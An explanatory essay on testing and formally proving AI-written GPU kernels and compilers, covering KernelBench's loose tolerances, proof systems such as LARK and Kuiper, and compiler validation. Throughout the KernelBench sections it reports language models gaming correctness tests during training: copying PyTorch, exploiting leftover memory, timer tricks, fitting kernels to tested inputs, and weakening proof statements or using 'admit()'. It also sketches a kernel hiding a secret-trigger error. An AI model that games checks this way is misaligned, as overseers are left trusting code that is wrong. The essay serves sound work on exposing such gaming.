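Novikov and colleagues present the tiling rule as a case of Gemini optimizing its own training. This is right in a narrow sense, because Gemini models wrote the rule and Google used it to train Gemini. But people chose the kernel and the goal, and had written the multiplication code.

The saving was also small, and the published figures suggest this was because the kernel took up little of the training time. If the kernel ran 1.23 times as fast, the time spent on it fell by about 19% (1 − 1/1.23). For this to shorten training by 1%, the kernel must have taken up about 5% of the training time (0.01/0.19), so even eliminating that time would have saved only about 5%. A 1% saving shortens a 100-day training run by one day, and ten such savings in a row would shorten it to about 90 days.

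The rule had almost no effect on what the next model learned, because it did not change the corpus, the architecture or the optimizer. With the old rule, the model would have learned from the same text in the same way, apart from rounding differences that might shift its final parameters slightly, much as a new random seed does. A trait of the Gemini models that wrote the rule seems unlikely to reach a successor model through a choice of tile sizes. The rule could still affect what the model learns indirectly, if developers used the time saved to train it for longer.

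Novikov and colleagues call the gains moderate and say the feedback loop takes months. They found that AlphaEvolve works better with stronger language models, so a better Gemini could help it find further savings. They also suggest training the next generation of models to reproduce what current models achieve with AlphaEvolve's help. This would change what the next models learn, and their developers would have to judge that change with outcome tests.

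## GPU kernels that pass tests while wrong

Google's engineers tested AlphaEvolve's attention kernel by comparing its outputs with the original's on random inputs. Research on AI-written kernels mostly relies on the same method, and much of it uses KernelBench, the public set of 250 tasks. Other researchers have found that KernelBench's test accepts a kernel that computes nothing and rejects a textbook matrix multiplication.

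### How KernelBench decides

Of the 250 tasks, 100 are single operations, 100 are short sequences of operations and 50 are whole networks. Each comes with a reference implementation in PyTorch, a popular library for building neural networks. Language models usually write the replacement in CUDA, NVIDIA's language for programming its GPUs. On each of the benchmark's five random inputs, every number in the output must match the reference within a tolerance that has two parts. If the reference gives r and the kernel gives k, the kernel passes when

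|k − r| ≤ a + b·|r|.

The absolute tolerance a matters most when the right answer is close to zero, and the relative tolerance b matters most when the answer is large. For 32-bit numbers, both are now 0.0001, down from 0.01.

The main score, fast_p, is the share of tasks on which the kernel passes and runs more than p times as fast as the reference. When Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab introduced the benchmark in February 2025, the best models matched PyTorch's speed on fewer than 20% of the tasks. Leading models now pass most of them, and researchers compete mainly on speed.

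### A softmax kernel that returns only zeros

Martínez and Sorensen (2026), in *The Next Frontier for AI-Generated Kernels*, audited the test by reviewing generated kernels and by planting mistakes in simple correct ones. The clearest failure involved softmax, which turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1. Transformers use it to decide how much weight each earlier token gets. For N inputs, output number i is

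y_i = e^(x_i) / (e^(x_1) + … + e^(x_N)).

The inputs 0, 0.5 and 1 give outputs of about 0.19, 0.31 and 0.51, so a kernel that returned zeros would clearly fail. But KernelBench applies softmax to rows of 393,216 numbers, each drawn from between 0 and 1:

- Each e^x is at least 1 and less than e, about 2.718.
- The sum of 393,216 such terms is at least 393,216.
- No output can therefore exceed e/393,216, or about 0.000007.

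The absolute tolerance of 0.0001 is about 14 times that limit, so a kernel that fills its output with zeros always passes. A kernel that returned 0.0001 everywhere would also pass, although each row would add up to 39 instead of 1.

Several less obvious mistakes also passed. One kernel skipped half of the output positions, and another stored every result one place too far to the right. Both failed on a smaller matrix, where their errors reached 0.00077 and 0.00065. A third kernel lacked a barrier, an instruction that makes parallel threads wait for one another. In softmax, each thread adds up part of a row, and without the barrier a thread may read another's subtotal before it is ready, which is called a race. NVIDIA's race detection tool caught this mistake, but it also reported races in NVIDIA's own matrix kernels, and those reports may be false alarms. The tool covers only one type of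 GPU memory.

Shorter rows would expose the all-zero kernel. With 1,000 numbers per row, the outputs average 0.001, ten times the tolerance. Martínez and Sorensen also suggest drawing inputs between 0 and 10, but this usually wouldn't help at the original row length. The largest output would be about 10/393,216, or 0.000025, still below the tolerance.

A transformer with the all-zero kernel would break visibly, because its attention layers would pass on no information. The kernel with the missing barrier is more worrying, because it gives the right answer whenever its threads happen to finish in the right order. The audit shows that such kernels pass the test, but not how often models write them.

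### A correct formula that fails

Another KernelBench task multiplies a matrix by a vector. Martínez and Sorensen submitted the textbook method, which multiplies matching numbers and adds the products from left to right. KernelBench rejected it because its output differed from PyTorch's by up to 53.5. PyTorch adds the same products in a different order.

As with AlphaEvolve's tiles, rounding makes the result depend on the order of addition, and the effect grows with the size of the sum. A 32-bit floating-point number has 24 significant binary digits, so between 131,072 and 262,144 the gap between neighbouring values it can represent is 1/64, or about 0.0156. Adding 0.005 to 200,000 four times in a row leaves the total at 200,000, because each increase is less than half a gap. Adding the four small numbers together first gives 0.02, which raises the total to 200,000.015625.

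In the rejected kernel, each output was the sum of 2^20 (about a million) products. If the inputs are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, a product averages 1/4 and the sum is about 262,000. (Martínez and Sorensen describe the outputs as "of order one", which seems to be a slip.) The difference of 53.5 is then 0.02% of the answer. KernelBench's tolerance is 0.0001 + 0.0001 × 262,000, or about 26, so the difference was about twice the tolerance.

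Compensated summation, which stores what each rounding loses and includes it in the next addition, reduced the difference to about 0.03. In the example above, the first 0.005 leaves the total at 200,000, but the computer stores the lost 0.005 and adds it to the next 0.005. The resulting 0.01 is more than half a gap, so the total rises to 200,000.015625, and the computer stores the excess of 0.005625. Because compensated summation is very accurate, most of the original difference probably came from the left-to-right kernel and not from PyTorch. The test had therefore detected a real loss of accuracy, but the task had no stated accuracy requirement.

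The choice of number format causes similar rejections. Five matrix multiplications in Triton, a kernel language based on Python, failed at a tolerance of 0.0001 and passed at 0.001. By default, Triton rounds the numbers it multiplies to a shorter format called TF32, which is faster on recent NVIDIA GPUs. All five passed once Martínez and Sorensen requested full precision, but they ran considerably slower.

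Raising the tolerance for every task would let these kernels pass, but also more wrong ones. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), a newer benchmark, instead sets a separate tolerance for each workload. For ordinary 16-bit and 32-bit tasks, it runs the reference repeatedly on random inputs, finds the absolute tolerance needed and adds a 25% margin. It also rejects all-zero outputs when the reference's outputs are not all zero.

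### Models trained against the test

Developers also use these tests as a training signal. In reinforcement learning, a model writes many kernels, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. *Kevin* (Baronio, Marsella and colleagues, 2025) scored passing kernels 0.3 plus their speed relative to PyTorch, and failing kernels 0. A model that copied the PyTorch code would therefore get 0.3 + 1 = 1.3.

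In early experiments, a small model often did this. It also wrote broken kernels that fell back on PyTorch when they failed. The training method made the problem worse because it rated each attempt relative to others on the same task. If one of 16 attempts is a copy and the other 15 fail, the average score is about 0.08 and the copy is nearly four standard deviations above it, so training strongly reinforces copying. A real attempt to write a kernel gets no credit if it has one small error.

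The test program also had a flaw: it ran the reference implementation first, and the tested kernel could then be given the same memory for its output. A kernel that computed only part of the answer passed because the rest of the correct answer was still in that memory. Baronio and colleagues fixed this by running the tested kernel first. They also scored code 0 if it contained PyTorch's ready-made operations or a fallback, and switched to a stronger model that could solve more tasks without gaming the test. They don't report how often the model gamed the test before and after these changes.

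Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, an update to the benchmark, describes similar tricks, along with kernels that do their work where the timer doesn't record it. It suggests comparing claimed speeds with the hardware's limits. Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices takes about 2 × 4,096³, or 137 billion, operations. An H100 GPU can do at most about 990 trillion per second in a common 16-bit format, so a reported time below 0.138 milliseconds must come from an error or a trick.

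The update also repaired tasks whose outputs hardly varied or were too close to zero. The evaluation organisation METR had earlier excluded 43 tasks for such problems. But Martínez and Sorensen still found the softmax failures in the updated version. The lab had enlarged many inputs to make timing more reliable, and softmax outputs get smaller as rows get longer. The lab does not report how often gaming occurs, and it warns that new exploits appear after it fixes the known ones.

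In *Dr. Kernel*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) report how often models' programs gamed the test. Their training system records which Triton kernels run and marks a program as incorrect if none do. During training with this check, the share of a 14-billion-parameter model's programs that gamed the test fell from about 20% to 3% on KernelBench's short sequences of operations. On single operations, the share was 1.7%, compared with about 10% for AutoTriton, an earlier model whose training only required the code to contain a Triton marker. A smaller model trained without the check stopped improving after about 50 steps.

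These rates probably include only the gaming that the check can detect. A model can pass the check by writing a real kernel for a trivial step and leaving the rest to PyTorch. In one such program, the model's kernel accounted for 0.014% of the GPU time. Liu and colleagues therefore added a reward for the share of GPU time spent in the model's own kernels.

### Wrong answers and borrowed code

A program that calls PyTorch breaks the benchmark's rules but usually gives the right numbers. An engineer who used it in a new model would lose a speedup but wouldn't introduce an error. In *KernelAudit*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) separated rule-breaking from wrong results. They took 716 kernel records from earlier projects and audited six tests that researchers use to accept or reject kernels, including KernelBench's.

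In the two main collections, the audit rejected 56% to 71% of the kernels that a test had accepted and that the audit could judge. Most of the rejected kernels used existing library code for the core calculation. The audit found wrong outputs in 4% to 10% of the test-accepted kernels. Human reviewers, who allowed library calls if the program declared them, put the overall failure rate at 44% to 52%. Across all the collections, the tests rejected 5% to 12% of the kernels that passed the audit.

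Library calls also inflate estimates of what models can write. In *Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?* (2026), Kimi K2.6 passed on 23 operations, but its own code did most of the computation in only 10. Claude Opus 4.7's own code did most of the computation on 26 operations, and the model was fully correct on 24. Comparing outputs can't show whether a model wrote the computation itself or called a library, however strict the tolerance, because the library returns the right answer.

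### Kernels fitted to the tested inputs

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. KernelBench's random inputs for it were all between 0 and 1. GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that checked for the benchmark's input size and returned the input unchanged, which passed with a measured speedup of 374 times. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) caught it by repeating the test with the inputs multiplied by −1. The paper also tested inputs multiplied by 3 and by 0.01, and found that such shortcuts affected 11.6% of the problems.

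The all-zero softmax kernel would still pass with these extra inputs at KernelBench's row length. Even when the inputs are multiplied by 3, no correct output can exceed e³/393,216, or about 0.00005, and Zhang and colleagues use a tolerance of 0.001. They keep the input size fixed because writing a kernel for one size is a legitimate way to speed it up. A kernel that fails at other sizes is wrong only if the specification allows those sizes.

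The specifications in Gallego (2026), *Gaming Without an Attacker*, do require kernels to work with settings other than those tested. Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 wrote kernels for 22 scientific and cryptographic tasks in Metal, Apple's GPU language. A simple search kept each new kernel that beat the previous best score on a visible set of sizes and other settings. No prompt encouraged cheating. In 53 runs the final kernel beat the starting one by at least 5%, but in 16 of these (30%) the gain didn't carry over to a setting the search had never used.

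Only two of those 16 kernels gave wrong answers on the new setting. Most of the others were tuned to the visible settings and slow elsewhere, and two had reached the hardware's speed limit. For example, GPT-5.5's kernel for a Fourier transform ran 2.95 times as fast as the original on the visible sizes but only 0.23 times as fast on the new one. Gemini's kernel for one cryptographic task ran 36.5 times as fast on the visible settings, but it had a wrong constant in a branch that the search never used. That task required exact agreement with the reference, so a looser tolerance was not the cause.

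The 30% figure is too low because three task descriptions accidentally included the new setting. In four runs, the model wrote a special branch for that setting and the kernel passed the final test. When Gallego removed the setting from the descriptions and repeated the runs, the model no longer wrote these branches. A held-out test therefore needs settings that a model can't read or easily guess.

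Varying the input size can also expose ordinary mistakes. Sarkar (2026), in *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, assembled 15 correct kernels and nine with planted errors of a kind language models make. All nine faulty kernels passed a test at one fixed size. Sarkar's test used many sizes, including awkward ones such as 3 and 1,025, and compared the outputs with a more precise 64-bit reference. It caught all nine faulty kernels and passed all 15 correct ones. With one more kernel in each group, the results were the same on five types of GPU.

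One planted error affects softmax. GPUs often process a row in blocks of a fixed length. If the row has three numbers and the block has four places, the kernel must fill the spare place with −∞, which adds e^(−∞) = 0 to the sum. The faulty kernel fills it with 0, which adds e^0 = 1, so for the input 0, 0, 0 it returns 1/4 for each number instead of 1/3. The error doesn't occur when a row fills its blocks exactly. The kernel passed all ten tests with regular sizes but failed six of ten with awkward ones.

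Sarkar planted the errors, so the study can't show how often real models make them. Its fixed-size test also seems to have been looser than KernelBench's. One error doubles the output of GELU, a common function that gives 0.84 for an input of 1, and a difference that large would fail even KernelBench's original tolerance of 0.01.

### What more tests can establish

If a kernel passes n independent random tests, we can be 95% confident that it fails on a smaller share of such inputs than

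1 − 0.05^(1/n).

This limit is 45% for five tests and 0.3% for 1,000, the number one project adopted after its model had gamed KernelBench. It applies only to inputs drawn in the same way as the tests. The ReLU kernel was right on every input between 0 and 1, so a million more of them would not have revealed the error that a single negative input exposed. Better tests therefore have to vary the size, range and sign of the inputs, and set the tolerance according to the size of the outputs.

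A test that calls a kernel only once can also miss errors. Li and colleagues found a kernel that was right on its first run and wrong on the next two. Their audit covered many such cases but missed two of 12 deliberately faulty kernels. One reused an outdated stored result, and the other was wrong only at sizes that the audit didn't try.

Tests can't show whether the multiplication that differed by 53.5 was acceptable until someone decides how much rounding error the model using it can tolerate.

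Tests are also very unlikely to find a deliberately hidden error. Martínez and Sorensen point out that a kernel could compute softmax correctly except when its input contains a secret value. If that value were two particular 32-bit numbers at the start of the input, tests using random bits would hit it about once in 2^64 attempts. A reviewer might notice the trigger in the code, but a model could obscure it. Martínez and Sorensen therefore want AI-written kernels to come with machine-checked proofs, which cover every allowed input.

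## Proofs that a GPU kernel matches its reference

Equivalence proofs used to take experts a lot of work for each program. Language models can now write many of these proofs, and a proof checker such as Lean verifies every step and rejects the proofs that are wrong. *LARK* (Zhang, Nie and colleagues, 2026) presents a system of this kind for kernels written by AI models.

### The theorem

LARK compares a kernel with a reference implementation in PyTorch. As before, r(x) is the reference's output on input x. Write K(m) for the contents of the GPU's memory after the kernel has run from starting memory m. The theorem is:

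for every input x and every starting memory m that holds x in the agreed place, the kernel finishes without a fault, and out(K(m)) = r(x).

Here "out" reads the result from its agreed place in memory. Both sides use exact real numbers, so they must be equal, with no error tolerance. The all-zero softmax kernel that KernelBench accepts could not satisfy this theorem, because every correct softmax output is greater than zero.

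The theorem must hold for every starting memory, so it also excludes kernels that pass tests by reusing an answer the reference left there.

The theorem has limits besides rounding. It covers only the sizes the task fixes, such as a 64 × 256 matrix times a 256 × 512 one. It also doesn't rule out writes beyond the memory a program has reserved. LARK's model of the GPU has unlimited memory, so such a write has no effect on the result, but on a real GPU it could crash the program or overwrite other data.

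### A matrix multiplication without a barrier

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the method with a kernel of about 300 lines in PTX, NVIDIA's assembly-like language. A group of 32 threads, called a warp, computes one tile of a matrix product. The threads copy a slab of each input matrix into shared memory, multiply the two slabs, add the result to a running total and move on to the next pair. Before they copy new slabs over the old ones, a barrier has to make them wait until all have finished reading.

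Suppose a row of the first matrix is 1, 3, a column of the second is 2, 4, and each slab holds one number. The right answer is 1·2 + 3·4 = 14. Without the barrier, a fast thread may replace the 1 with the 3 before a slow thread has read the 1, and the slow thread then gets 3·2 + 3·4 = 18. PTX does not guarantee that the read happens first, and tests can miss the error, as they did with the softmax kernel that lacked a barrier.

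LARK first proves that no such race can happen. For the stretch of code between two barriers, let W_i be the set of memory locations that thread i writes and R_i the set that it reads. For any two different threads i and j, Lean must confirm that

W_i ∩ W_j = ∅ and W_i ∩ R_j = ∅.

If the barrier is missing, the threads read one slab and store the next within the same stretch, so some location belongs to both W_i and R_j. The proof then fails, and LARK reports the two threads and the location. With the barrier in place, the threads' execution order cannot affect the result, so the rest of the proof can treat them as running one after another.

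A language model then rewrites the instructions as loops over whole tiles, proves that the rewriting preserves what they compute, and proves that the loops compute the matrix product. The last proof uses induction. If the running total equals the sum of the first j slab products, one more pass makes it the sum of the first j + 1, and after all 16 passes it is the full product. A mistake by the language model leads only to a failed proof. A failed proof doesn't show that the kernel is wrong, because the model may not have found the argument.

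Programmers do make this kind of mistake. The fastest kernels in a widely cited NVIDIA tutorial on adding up lists of numbers rely on the threads of a warp moving in step, which newer NVIDIA software no longer guarantees. In *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels*, Driscoll, Dubey and colleagues (2026) ran their checker, Volta, on the tutorial's seven kernels. It confirmed the first four and rejected the last three because of races.

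### What each system proves, and how often

Volta runs two PTX kernels with symbols in place of numbers and compares the resulting formulas. For two inputs a and b, a simple softmax kernel gives e^a / (e^a + e^b) as its first output. The version in FlashAttention subtracts the larger input, M, from both inputs and gives e^(a−M) / (e^(a−M) + e^(b−M)). Multiplying top and bottom by e^M turns the second formula into the first. Volta finds such identities automatically, in less than three minutes for every kernel that Driscoll and colleagues tried. But it compares only the first block of threads in each kernel and assumes the others behave the same way, so it would miss a mistake confined to a later block.

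In *ProofWright* (Chatterjee, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2025), a language model annotates a CUDA kernel with the memory each thread may read or write. The VerCors verifier then checks that the threads keep to these permissions and never conflict. For some kernels, ProofWright also proves that the output is correct. Martínez and Sorensen instead had language models write new kernels in Kuiper, a programming language whose verifier checks each kernel's proof before other software translates the kernel into CUDA.

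| System | What it proves | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Volta | Two kernels compute the same formula and have no races | 4 of 7 tutorial kernels, with the other 3 rejected for races |
| ProofWright | No races or illegal memory accesses | 74 of 100 KernelBench Level 1 tasks |
| ProofWright | The same, plus equivalence with the PyTorch program | 14 of those 100 tasks |
| Kuiper | No races or illegal memory accesses, plus the right output apart from rounding | 100 of 100 Level 1 tasks |
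| LARK | No races or faults, plus equivalence with the PyTorch program | 10 of 12 single operations, 5 of 5 combined operations, 9 of 10 adapted production kernels |

These success rates aren't directly comparable. ProofWright had to verify kernels that were written by a language model and not designed for proof. Its 14 full successes are all operations such as ReLU, in which each thread computes one output by itself, and it could not handle sums across threads. Kuiper's models could choose algorithms that were easy to prove, and a person designed much of the shared code and reviewed the results. Kuiper's kernels are slower than hand-tuned CUDA, but one proof can cover many sizes and number types.

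LARK's single and combined operations come from KernelCraft, a benchmark of low-level kernels. The language model GLM 5.3 proved 10 of the 12 single operations in PTX, 10 in AMD's equivalent of CUDA, and 9 in CUDA itself, at about $73 in fees per proved kernel. Most of the failed attempts ran out of money during a long proof, and none revealed an error in a kernel. GLM 5.3 proved only one of the five combined operations, while Claude Opus 5.5 proved all five, so stronger models will probably be able to prove more kernels. On the benchmark's small inputs, the proved PTX kernels ran on average 5.5 times as fast as ordinary PyTorch.

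Zhang and colleagues also changed one detail in each of 42 copies of proved kernels so that the copy computed the wrong result or had a race, and LARK rejected all 42.

The proofs about production kernels call for more caution. These kernels come from open-source projects that developers use to run or train language models, but Zhang and colleagues had to adapt them first. Most changes affected only the form of the code, but nine of the ten kernels also differ from the originals in what they compute. For example, one original expands its 4-bit weights as it multiplies by them. The version that LARK proved leaves out this expansion, so the theorem about it doesn't cover the code people run.

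The tenth kernel, a softmax from the training project llm.c, has a race. In the counterexample, one thread reads the last cell of a row while another thread writes to it. The kernel discards the value read, so its output is still correct, but LARK rejects the kernel because the race condition above also covers unused values. After Zhang and colleagues changed one line so that each thread reads only the cell it is about to write, LARK proved the kernel correct.

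Chatterjee and colleagues also report a race in a sigmoid kernel written by GPT-4.1, and NVIDIA's race detection tool missed it. The kernel processes four numbers at a time and handles up to three leftovers separately. In the printed code, two blocks of threads can write the result for the same leftover only if each block has one or two threads, while most kernels use at least 128 per block. Even then, the two blocks would write the same value. This race and the previous one break the rules of the programming language, but neither is likely to have made a model's calculations wrong. The races in the NVIDIA tutorial are more serious because those threads need results from each other.

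### The trusted base

For LARK and Kuiper, the trusted base that the proofs take for granted has four main parts:

- The formal statement of the reference. PyTorch is a program, so someone has to restate each of its operations as mathematics. In LARK's case, a language model wrote these restatements, and a program compared them with PyTorch on random inputs.
- The hardware model, which defines what each instruction does. Zhang and colleagues compared their definitions with real GPUs on random numbers and found that they had defined one instruction as e^x when it computes 2^x.
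- The proof checker. LARK relies on Lean, and Kuiper on a verifier called F* and an automatic solver. Martínez and Sorensen note that tools of all these kinds have had bugs that let false statements through.
- The compiler. The proofs concern PTX, CUDA or Kuiper code, so an error in the software that translates it for the chip could make a proved kernel wrong.

The program that starts the kernel must also pass it the right addresses and sizes.

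Random testing is therefore still used, but now on definitions that many kernels share. An error in one of them could invalidate many proofs at once, but people have time to examine these definitions because they change much less often than the kernels do.

### How an agent could prove the wrong statement

A checker can confirm that a proof establishes its statement, but not that the statement is what the user wanted. An agent that writes both the statement and the proof can choose a statement that is too weak. For softmax, it might prove only that every output is positive and that each row adds up to 1. A kernel that ignores its N inputs and always returns 1/N meets both conditions. An agent could also add a precondition that no input meets, such as a length that is both above and below zero, and then any kernel would satisfy the statement. In F*, it could write "admit()", which tells the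 verifier to accept a step without proof.

*ProofWright* may contain an example of an incorrect kernel that would pass verification. The language model correctly proved that ReLU equals (x + |x|)/2, but the final kernel, as printed, omits the brackets and computes x + |x|/2, which gives 3 instead of 2 when x = 2. The specification attached to the kernel has the same mistake, so a verifier would not catch it. This may be only a misprint, because Chatterjee and colleagues compared the specifications with the original definitions by hand. Almost any test against PyTorch would reveal such an error, which is a good reason to keep testing kernels that have proofs.

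Early on, Kuiper's agents also avoided the work by repeatedly submitting programs that called PyTorch or bypassed the verified kernel. Martínez and Sorensen banned this in the instructions, searched the code for commands such as "admit()", which accepts a step without proof, and had a person review every solution. A few steps about which parts of the GPU can access a given resource still rely on "admit()", so the proofs for the 100 tasks are not quite complete.

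Human review is practical because a specification can be much shorter than the kernel. For matrix multiplication, it is one line:

c_ij = a_i1·b_1j + a_i2·b_2j + … + a_in·b_nj.

If a search tries 1,000 versions of a 300-line kernel, a reviewer would have to read 300,000 lines to cover them all. The specification is the same for every version, so one careful reading is enough. Martínez and Sorensen told their agents to reuse existing specifications for this reason. In LARK, fixed software builds the theorem from the task's description, without input from the agents that write the proofs. Zhang and colleagues also proved in advance that the theorem's preconditions can always be met.

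### Errors that exact arithmetic hides

Volta, LARK and most of the Kuiper proofs treat numbers as exact, but GPUs round. The two softmax formulas above are equal over the real numbers, so Volta accepts either as a replacement for the other. If both inputs are 100, however, the simple kernel has to compute e^100, which is about 2.7 × 10^43. The largest 32-bit floating-point number is about 3.4 × 10^38, so the kernel divides infinity by infinity and returns NaN ("not a number"), the code for an undefined value. The FlashAttention version first subtracts 100 from both inputs and correctly returns 1/2.

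Martínez and Sorensen report that the proofs guarantee the exact floating-point result for 14 of the 100 Kuiper tasks, although their appendix table marks 22. The other proofs show only that the output approximates the right formula, with no limit on the error. The matrix-vector multiplication that differed from PyTorch by 53.5 satisfies the same specification as the compensated version that differed by 0.03. LARK checks rounding with an ordinary GPU test instead of a proof and reports the test's tolerance next to the theorem.

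Browne, Lee and Salvi (2026), in *Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe*, prove that a kernel and its reference give the same 32-bit numbers. They use Lean for this proof and VerCors to rule out races and illegal memory accesses. Lean has no exact definition of how a GPU computes e^x, so they treat e^x as an unknown function and require both programs to apply it to the same numbers. If the reference computes a sigmoid as 1/(1 + e^(−x)), a kernel that uses the same formula passes, but one that computes e^x/(1 + e^x) does not, even though the two formulas are equal over the real numbers. The proof holds on a real GPU only if both programs use the same routine to compute e^x.

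Browne and colleagues tried 30 KernelBench tasks. With Claude Opus 5, they proved equivalence for all 30, safety for 23 and both for 22. With GPT-5.6 Terra, they proved equivalence for 18, safety for 23 and both for 11. The equivalence proofs apply to a version of each kernel in which the threads run one after another, and Browne and colleagues trust the software that produces this version.

This method reveals differences that a proof over the real numbers can't. Floating-point arithmetic has both +0 and −0, and one of Claude's ReLU kernels returned −0 where the reference returns +0. The two compare as equal, but dividing 1 by −0 gives −∞, while dividing 1 by +0 gives +∞. In a softmax kernel, GPT-5.6 Terra used a maximum function that ignores NaN, while the reference's maximum passes it on. Neither difference seems likely to harm a model. In the softmax, a single NaN would turn the row's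 sum into NaN anyway, so the final outputs would probably be the same.

A larger drawback of requiring identical numbers is that it fixes the order of addition. Driscoll and colleagues point out that optimized kernels almost never match their reference exactly, since most optimizations reorder the arithmetic. Even a perfect match with the formal reference doesn't guarantee a match with PyTorch, which may add in a different order. If the formal reference adds from left to right, the kernel that was off by 53.5 would match it exactly.

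A proved limit on the rounding error would allow reordering and still exclude bad kernels. When a kernel adds n positive products from left to right in 32-bit arithmetic, the standard worst-case error is about n/2^24 of the total. For that KernelBench task, which has roughly one million products, the limit is about 16,000, far more than the observed 53.5. A kernel that adds the products in pairs, then adds those sums in pairs, and so on, needs only 20 rounds of addition, which lowers the limit to about 0.3. So a useful guarantee is possible for some algorithms, but neither LARK nor Kuiper proves such limits yet.

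Small rounding errors can matter if they all point the same way. *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails* (2025) examines a failure that users had reported for more than two years. When they trained the language model GPT-2 with FlashAttention in BF16, a 16-bit format with only eight significant binary digits, the loss suddenly exploded after several thousand steps. Training was stable with standard attention or 32-bit numbers. FlashAttention's formula is right, so a proof over the real numbers would not have predicted the failure. (LARK does not yet accept kernels that use BF16.)

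The paper traces the explosion to two causes. The rounding errors were biased, tending to have the same sign, and the model's internal representations had become so similar in structure that the errors built up. If 10,000 errors of 0.001 have random signs, they typically add up to about 0.1, but if they all have the same sign, they add up to 10. Each error could still be small enough to pass a test that checks one kernel call at a time.

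Developers could hardly miss an exploding loss, but a weaker bias might only shift the model's final parameters a little, and nobody would have a reason to look for it. A specification could limit the bias as well as the size of the errors, but developers would first have to know how much bias training can tolerate. In the GPT-2 case, they learned that the kernel's bias was too large only when training failed.

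## Compilers and the methods that check them

The proofs in LARK and Kuiper assume the compiler is correct, but an error in one compiler pass can affect every program that goes through it. Flaws can also carry over into later versions of a compiler, because developers often compile the next version with the current one.

### What a pass must preserve

Suppose a pass replaces x + 0 with x to save an addition. This never changes the result for integers, but for floating-point numbers it fails when x is −0, because −0 + 0 gives +0. The difference can show up in a later division, as with the ReLU kernel that returned −0. Replacing x − 0 with x is valid, since subtracting +0 leaves even −0 unchanged.

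LLVM had a less obvious form of this mistake. *Alive2* (Lopes, Lee and colleagues, 2021) describes a program that multiplies two numbers and then adds +0. A flag on the multiplication allows a result of zero to have either sign. Adding +0 turns either zero into +0, but LLVM removed the addition, so the program could output −0.

As the flag shows, a program may permit several results, and a compiler is free to pick one of them. Leroy, in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*, therefore sets a one-way requirement. For a source program S and its compiled version P,

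if S cannot go wrong, every behaviour of P is also a behaviour of S.

A program goes wrong when it does something that the language leaves undefined, such as dividing by zero in C. In *Alive2 Part 1*, Lopes and Regehr use the term refinement for the relation between code and a valid replacement for it. In their example, one function returns x/y, and another returns 8888 if y is 0 and x/y otherwise. A compiler may replace the first with the second, because the first has no defined result when y is 0. It may not replace the second with the first, because the program would then lose its defined result for that case.

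### Proving the compiler once

CompCert is a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that, for every source program, it either reports an error or produces code that meets this requirement. A compiler that rejected every program would also satisfy the theorem, so CompCert's developers still need tests to find out whether it is useful. The version Leroy describes took about three person-years and 42,000 lines in the proof assistant Coq, with three quarters of the lines for the proof itself. On a small set of programs, the code it produced ran 12% slower than code from GCC, a widely used compiler, at its second optimization level. CompCert now handles almost all of the C language and four families of processors.

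Csmith, a program that generates random C programs, provided an independent test of that proof. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) compiled each program with several compilers and compared the outputs. They didn't need to know the correct output, because if two outputs differ, at least one compiler is wrong. The comparison works only if each program has a single meaning, so Csmith has to avoid the 191 kinds of undefined behaviour in the C standard.

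Yang and colleagues reported more than 325 compiler bugs in three years. All 11 compilers they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others. One version of GCC, for example, produced code that treated 1 as greater than 255.

CompCert's errors were all outside the proved translation. Six were in the part that reads C code, which the proof didn't yet cover. Two others involved an instruction for reserving memory. To reserve 44,432 bytes, CompCert gave the instruction the number −44,432, but its 16-bit field can't hold a number below −32,768. The proof didn't catch this because the formal description of the processor had left out the limit. The assembler, a separate program, rejected the code. About six years of processor time spent on testing revealed no bugs in CompCert's optimization passes, while every other compiler tested had bugs in its own. This is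 strong evidence for proof, although it doesn't extend to floating-point rewrites such as simplifying x + 0, because Csmith's test programs contained no floating-point numbers.

### Checking each translation

LLVM has about 2.6 million lines of code, and proving a compiler of that size correct is still impractical, according to Lopes and colleagues. Their tool Alive2 instead checks each translation after the compiler has made it, a method called translation validation. Alive2 turns the versions of a function from before and after a compiler pass into logical formulas. An automatic solver then looks for an input on which the new version does something the old one could not. The solver either finds such an input, proves that there is none, or runs out of time.

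Lopes and colleagues ran Alive2 on LLVM's own test suite, which LLVM was passing, and reported 47 new bugs. The suite had missed them because its checks are often coarse. A test of whether LLVM replaces a division with a faster shift may check only that the output contains a shift instruction, not that the output is right. Other errors came from the specification, LLVM's reference manual, which was vague about how an instruction that chooses between two values should treat undefined ones. The manual allowed at least five readings, and LLVM relied on several of them in different places. LLVM's developers had to agree on a meaning before anyone could call a pass right or wrong.

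Alive2 caught 29 of 36 bugs that other people had reported. It missed one because the error appeared only after a loop had run about 65,000 times, and Alive2 checks only the first few iterations. On real software, it often gives no result. When LLVM compiled the database program SQLite, its passes changed about 12,200 functions. Alive2 proved 2,314 of the changes correct and found 38 wrong, but most of the rest used features it didn't support or took too long to check. Its results also depend on the solver being correct, and during the project Lopes and colleagues found six bugs that could make the solver give false answers.

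A compiler can combine the two methods. One of CompCert's passes assigns values to registers, and two values that the program needs at the same time must not share a register. Good methods for this are hard to prove correct, so CompCert uses an unproved one. A small, proved checker then examines each result and stops the compilation if two values conflict. The same arrangement could make a pass written by an AI system safe to use, because the checker's guarantee doesn't depend on how the pass was written.

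### Tensor compilers and AI agents

Compilers for neural networks work on tensors, which are arrays of numbers with any number of axes, such as a list with one axis or a matrix with two. XLA, Google's compiler for its TPUs and other chips, applies hundreds of rewrite rules to tensor programs, and each rule should hold for any number of axes.

Arora, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *TensorRight*, give a rule that holds for lists but not for matrices. One side keeps the first half of the positions along each axis (rounded up), and the other keeps every second position. Both then set to zero every entry whose position is past the first along all axes. For the list a, b, c, the first side gives a, b and then a, 0. The second gives a, c and then also a, 0. For a 3 × 3 matrix with rows a b c, d e f and g h i, however, the first side gives

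[a b ; d 0]

and the second gives

[a c ; g 0].

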